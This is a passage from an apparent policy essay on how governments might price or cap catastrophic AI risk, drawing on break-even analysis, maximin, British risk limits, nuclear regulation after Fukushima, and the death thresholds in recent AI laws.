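OMB's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, recommends break-even calculations, which it calls threshold analysis, when an agency can't put a value on an important benefit. The circular was reinstated in February 2025, and the White House list of budget memoranda shows no change to it between then and late June 2026. The draft of the 2023 revision also discussed catastrophes directly. Under that draft, an agency that knew roughly how bad a catastrophe would be, but not how much a rule would change its probability, could show how large the change would have to be for the rule to break even. OMB has withdrawn the revision, but nothing in the 2003 circular prevents an agency from doing the same calculation.

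Under the 2003 circular, an agency should present more than a threshold if its rule has economic effects of $1 billion a year or more. It should also present a formal analysis of the uncertainties, with probabilities, and it may ask experts to supply them. An agency proposing a $10 billion AI rule would probably have to use figures like the tournament's and defend them in court. A tax-funded research program comes under a different circular, A-94, whose earlier version OMB restored in April 2025. Robinson, in an article on Circular A-4, observes that the costs of direct federal spending are less visible than those of regulation, so a research budget may meet less resistance than a rule that costs the same.

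Break-even analysis is easiest when the unknown is how much a benefit is worth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, illustrates the method with a rule that costs $105 million a year and makes rivers cleaner. People have some idea of what cleaner rivers are worth to them, so they can judge whether $105 million is too much. Similarly, NHTSA knew roughly how many deaths the rear-camera rule would prevent. It didn't know the value of sparing parents the lifelong anguish of killing their own child, which Sunstein (2024) suggests the standard VSL left out. For AI, DOT can supply the value of a death, but nobody can say how many deaths a rule would prevent.

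Sunstein wants agencies to use break-even analysis widely, with known values such as the VSL as a guide to unknown ones. In a reply, *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) accepts that the method can help but doubts that it makes hard decisions more rational. An agency that can't estimate a risk may not be able to set sensible upper and lower bounds on it either. Farber lists disasters that officials failed to anticipate, such as terrorists using passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami causing reactors to melt down. Years without an accident encourage officials to treat a small risk as no risk, and colleagues who think alike reinforce the habit.

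He also warns against asking only whether a rule will probably cover its cost. A rule that will probably fall a little short may still have a small chance of preventing an enormous loss. That small chance is almost the whole case for acting on AI, since even the most worried group in the tournament thought humanity would probably survive the century.

Farber's other warning is that break-even analysis turns a choice among many options into a yes-or-no question. The Justice Department's standards to prevent rape in prisons passed the test so easily that several commenters asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber finds dubious. Learning that a $10 billion AI program needs to cut the risk by 2 in a million to break even doesn't show whether $5 billion or $50 billion would be better. Officials should apply the test to each additional $10 billion, but that requires knowing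 how quickly the returns fall, and Jones disagrees sharply with Shulman and Thornley about this.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein argues that when nobody can assign probabilities at all, governments should sometimes follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can allow a new kind of AI system or delay it for a year. If the system is safe, allowing it is worth $500 billion more than delaying it. If it isn't, allowing it kills everyone. Maximin favors delay, and would still do so if the gain were $5 trillion. Weitzman's dismal theorem supports similar caution but, unlike maximin, uses probabilities.

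Sunstein would apply maximin only when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much, so he doesn't recommend it for everyday risks. With these limits, the rule avoids its best-known criticism, which the economist John Harsanyi made in 1975. He imagined somebody in New York who could keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay, which is absurd. Sunstein's version doesn't apply to her, because she knows that crashes are extremely rare.

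Two difficulties remain in applying maximin to AI. First, probabilities are seldom wholly unknown. A government that has seen forecasts of 0.38% and 3% has some information about the risk, which maximin ignores because it compares only worst outcomes. Second, delay may also have a terrible worst outcome, such as a pandemic that a better AI would have helped to stop, or a reckless foreign company building the dangerous system first. Sunstein himself has made this point against stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should restrict an activity until they know it is safe. If both options could end in disaster, maximin may not distinguish between them.

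The most serious difficulty with maximin is that it ignores partial progress. If safety research lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, extinction is still the worst possible outcome. Applied strictly, the rule therefore supports only measures that eliminate the risk, not those that halve it. It can't guide most AI safety budgets, and applies mainly to bans that every country would have to obey.

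A gentler version works with ranges. Farber describes a rule under which an official who can't choose between several sets of probabilities takes a weighted average of the best and the worst expected results. Consider a program that costs $100 billion a year and removes a tenth of the yearly risk of extinction:

- On the superforecasters' figure, it prevents deaths worth about $24 billion a year, a net loss of $76 billion.
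- On the domain experts' figure, it prevents deaths worth about $186 billion, a net gain of $86 billion.

The program passes if the official gives the more alarming forecast a weight of at least 47%. This reduces the disagreement to one explicit number, though she still has to choose the weight. A related method also accounts for how far she trusts each forecast and how much she dislikes the risk of trusting the wrong one. Farber admits that officials may be unable to supply those numbers.

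He also mentions rules that do not weigh gains against losses. One discards any strategy known to be dangerous. Another, a reliability constraint, requires the chance of a specified disaster to stay below a fixed level. Safety regulators have used limits of this kind for decades.

### The British limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. If an activity gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable. In between, companies must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is the same test that governed train protection. The duty to make such risks "as low as reasonably practicable" dates from a 1974 law.

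The price of a death still matters in the middle band, but as a minimum. British nuclear inspectors have taken as a starting point that the cost of a safety measure may exceed its benefit by a factor of about 2 for small risks to the public and about 10 for large ones. With a VPF of £2 million, that means spending £4 million to £20 million to prevent a death, depending on the risk. Two decisions by British ministers fit this range. They rejected full train protection at about seven times the railway value and required the cheaper system at two or three times that value.

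The two groups of forecasters give estimates of AI risk that fall in different bands. The domain experts' figure amounts to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,600 for everyone alive, nearly four times the British limit, above which no benefit justifies a risk. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000, in the upper part of the middle band. At the American VSL, removing a tenth of that risk is worth about $24 billion a year to Americans. A regulator that followed the British practice would require the reduction even if it cost $47 billion, or $235 billion if the regulator applied the largest factor.

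The limits weren't designed for a danger that everyone shares. If every American ran a separate 1-in-10,000 risk each year, about 34,000 people would die annually, somewhat fewer than die on the roads. A 1-in-10,000 annual risk of extinction would most likely kill no one in a given year, but it could kill everyone. British guidance separately limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 people or more to 1 in 5,000 a year, but that is of little help in choosing a limit for an event that would kill 8 billion.

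Official limits on the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). British regulators considered a chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for dangerous goods in transit, while Swiss regulators considered 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the gap must come from differences in what the limits cover, but a 100,000-fold difference suggests that many of the limits were set by habit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries, and that few worked them out from costs and benefits.

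### Limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, propose similar limits for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. They distinguish three quantities that a regulator could cap. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's capabilities, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, are a better guide, and companies can test them. Risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm, is what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

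One proposal is to use risk limits to set capability limits. A company or regulator would start with a risk limit such as "this model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in a million." It would then trace how a model could contribute to such an attack, find the level of capability that would break the limit, and test new models for that capability. Any model that reached that level would need stronger safeguards before release. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similarly indirect way when they decide what equipment to require.

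The paper's main argument for limits is that they are stated in terms of harm to the public, so they may bring companies' decisions closer to what society cares about. Setting limits in advance also guards against wishful thinking, because almost any risk can seem acceptable once a model is finished and a competitor is about to release its own. A limit on deaths would also let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, just as a single VSL lets a government compare road barriers with vaccines.

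The same incentive then applies to the estimate, because a company that must stay below 1 in a million has good reason to calculate 0.9 in a million. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the problem to a different expert, such as the idea, acquisition of materials, production, formulation and release of a biological agent, so that no single expert could produce the desired total. This would make cheating harder but wouldn't make the answer accurate. If all five estimates were three times too high, their product would be 243 times too high.

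Someone also has to choose what the limit covers. If it covers only the risk that one model adds, each company may argue that its own model adds almost nothing because a rival's already offers the same help. Ten companies could all stay within the limit while the total risk kept rising. Koessler and colleagues warn about a version of this in which each company behaves recklessly because it expects the others to. They suggest 12 months as one possible period for the limit to cover, but admit that developing a biological weapon could take several years and would then fall outside it.

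Limits don't avoid the question of what a death is worth either. The paper says that anyone who sets a limit has to weigh the benefits of the activity, the cost of precautions, and the mistakes in both directions that uncertainty will cause. Maritime regulators used aviation to derive an acceptable number of deaths per unit of benefit, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. That measure would work badly for AI, because much of AI's value, such as scientific discovery, may never appear in a company's revenue.

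For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions for now, not determine them. A breach might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission more tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do and may add estimates of the risk itself.

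### Reactors and the missing filters

Nuclear regulators have the longest experience of combining limits with a price. The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986. One is that people living close to a plant should have a risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident no greater than a thousandth of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same fraction to cancer deaths.

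The NRC also puts a price on radiation exposure. It measures a population's exposure in person-rems, so one person who receives one rem counts the same as ten people who each receive a tenth of a rem. In 1995 it multiplied a VSL of $3 million by the chance of death or serious illness from one rem, about 7 in 10,000, and rounded the result to $2,000 per person-rem. It raised the figure to $5,200 in 2022, mainly because the VSL had risen. The staff can compare the cost of proposed equipment with the value of the exposure and other damage it would prevent.

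The Fukushima accident of March 2011 tested both methods. Three reactors melted down, and the operators had to release gas to stop the containment structures from bursting. Filters on the vents would have caught much of the radioactive material. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for all of them, at roughly $15 million each, although the benefits they could price didn't cover the cost. They argued that the containments were a weak last line of defense and that the probabilities were too uncertain to rely on. In March 2013 the commissioners ordered vents that would work during a severe accident but didn't require filters. They asked for more study of filters and dropped the idea in 2015, after the staff found that the risk of cancer near the plants was already far below the safety goal.

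The decision depended heavily on how often reactors melt. The staff's working estimate was about 2 in 100,000 per reactor each year. At that rate, a reactor would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of melting over 25 years, so a $15 million filter would break even only if it prevented $30 billion of damage in an accident. Worldwide experience suggests a higher rate, about 1 in 3,000 per reactor each year. Five reactors had melted in major accidents at power plants, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation. At the higher rate, the filter would break even if it prevented less than $2 billion of damage. The Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at nearly $200 billion in 2016, and a filter that prevented even a few percent of that would have been worth its cost.

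Neither rate is clearly right. Chernobyl had a design that no American plant uses, and the Fukushima reactors stood in the path of a tsunami. But switching rates changes the result 17-fold, while the NRC's later increase in the price of radiation changed it less than threefold. Sweden had fitted filters to all its reactors by the end of the 1980s, after the accident at Three Mile Island and about two decades before the one at Fukushima.

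The NRC could estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, and correct the estimate using a few real accidents. AI developers have no comparable list of parts whose failures add up to a catastrophe. So the case for precautions that work under many different assumptions is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power, where the NRC's staff argued for them unsuccessfully.

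### Numbers in AI laws

Some AI laws now use a number of deaths to define the risks they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk." The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

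California's figures of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, define which dangers a company has to write about. They don't set the probability at which a danger becomes unacceptable, as a British risk limit does, or the amount a company must spend to reduce it. California leaves the company to choose its own thresholds for capabilities. The figures can't be divided to find the value of a life, because the law counts serious injuries together with deaths and never compares either with the cost of a precaution. The division would give $20 million per life in California and $10 million under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which used 100 people and the same $1 billion.

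The European Union's AI Act also uses a number of deaths to trigger reporting, but sets it much lower. Developers of the most powerful models must document and report any "serious incident," which includes the death of one person. The act identifies these models mainly by whether training them took more than 10^25 computing operations.

No government appears to have put a monetary value on deaths when assessing a rule for frontier AI, although few such assessments are public. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of its AI Act estimated what compliance would cost companies and described the safety gains in words. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after that assessment. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report on their largest training runs, but the proposal never took effect. The department estimated the paperwork at about 5,000 hours a year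 and didn't price the harm that the reports might prevent.

Pricing deaths would have made little difference to laws as light as these. If a disclosure law cost developers a total of $100 million a year, it would break even at DOT's value by preventing seven expected deaths a year. It would pass a cost-benefit test whether the legislature set its threshold at 50 deaths or 100.
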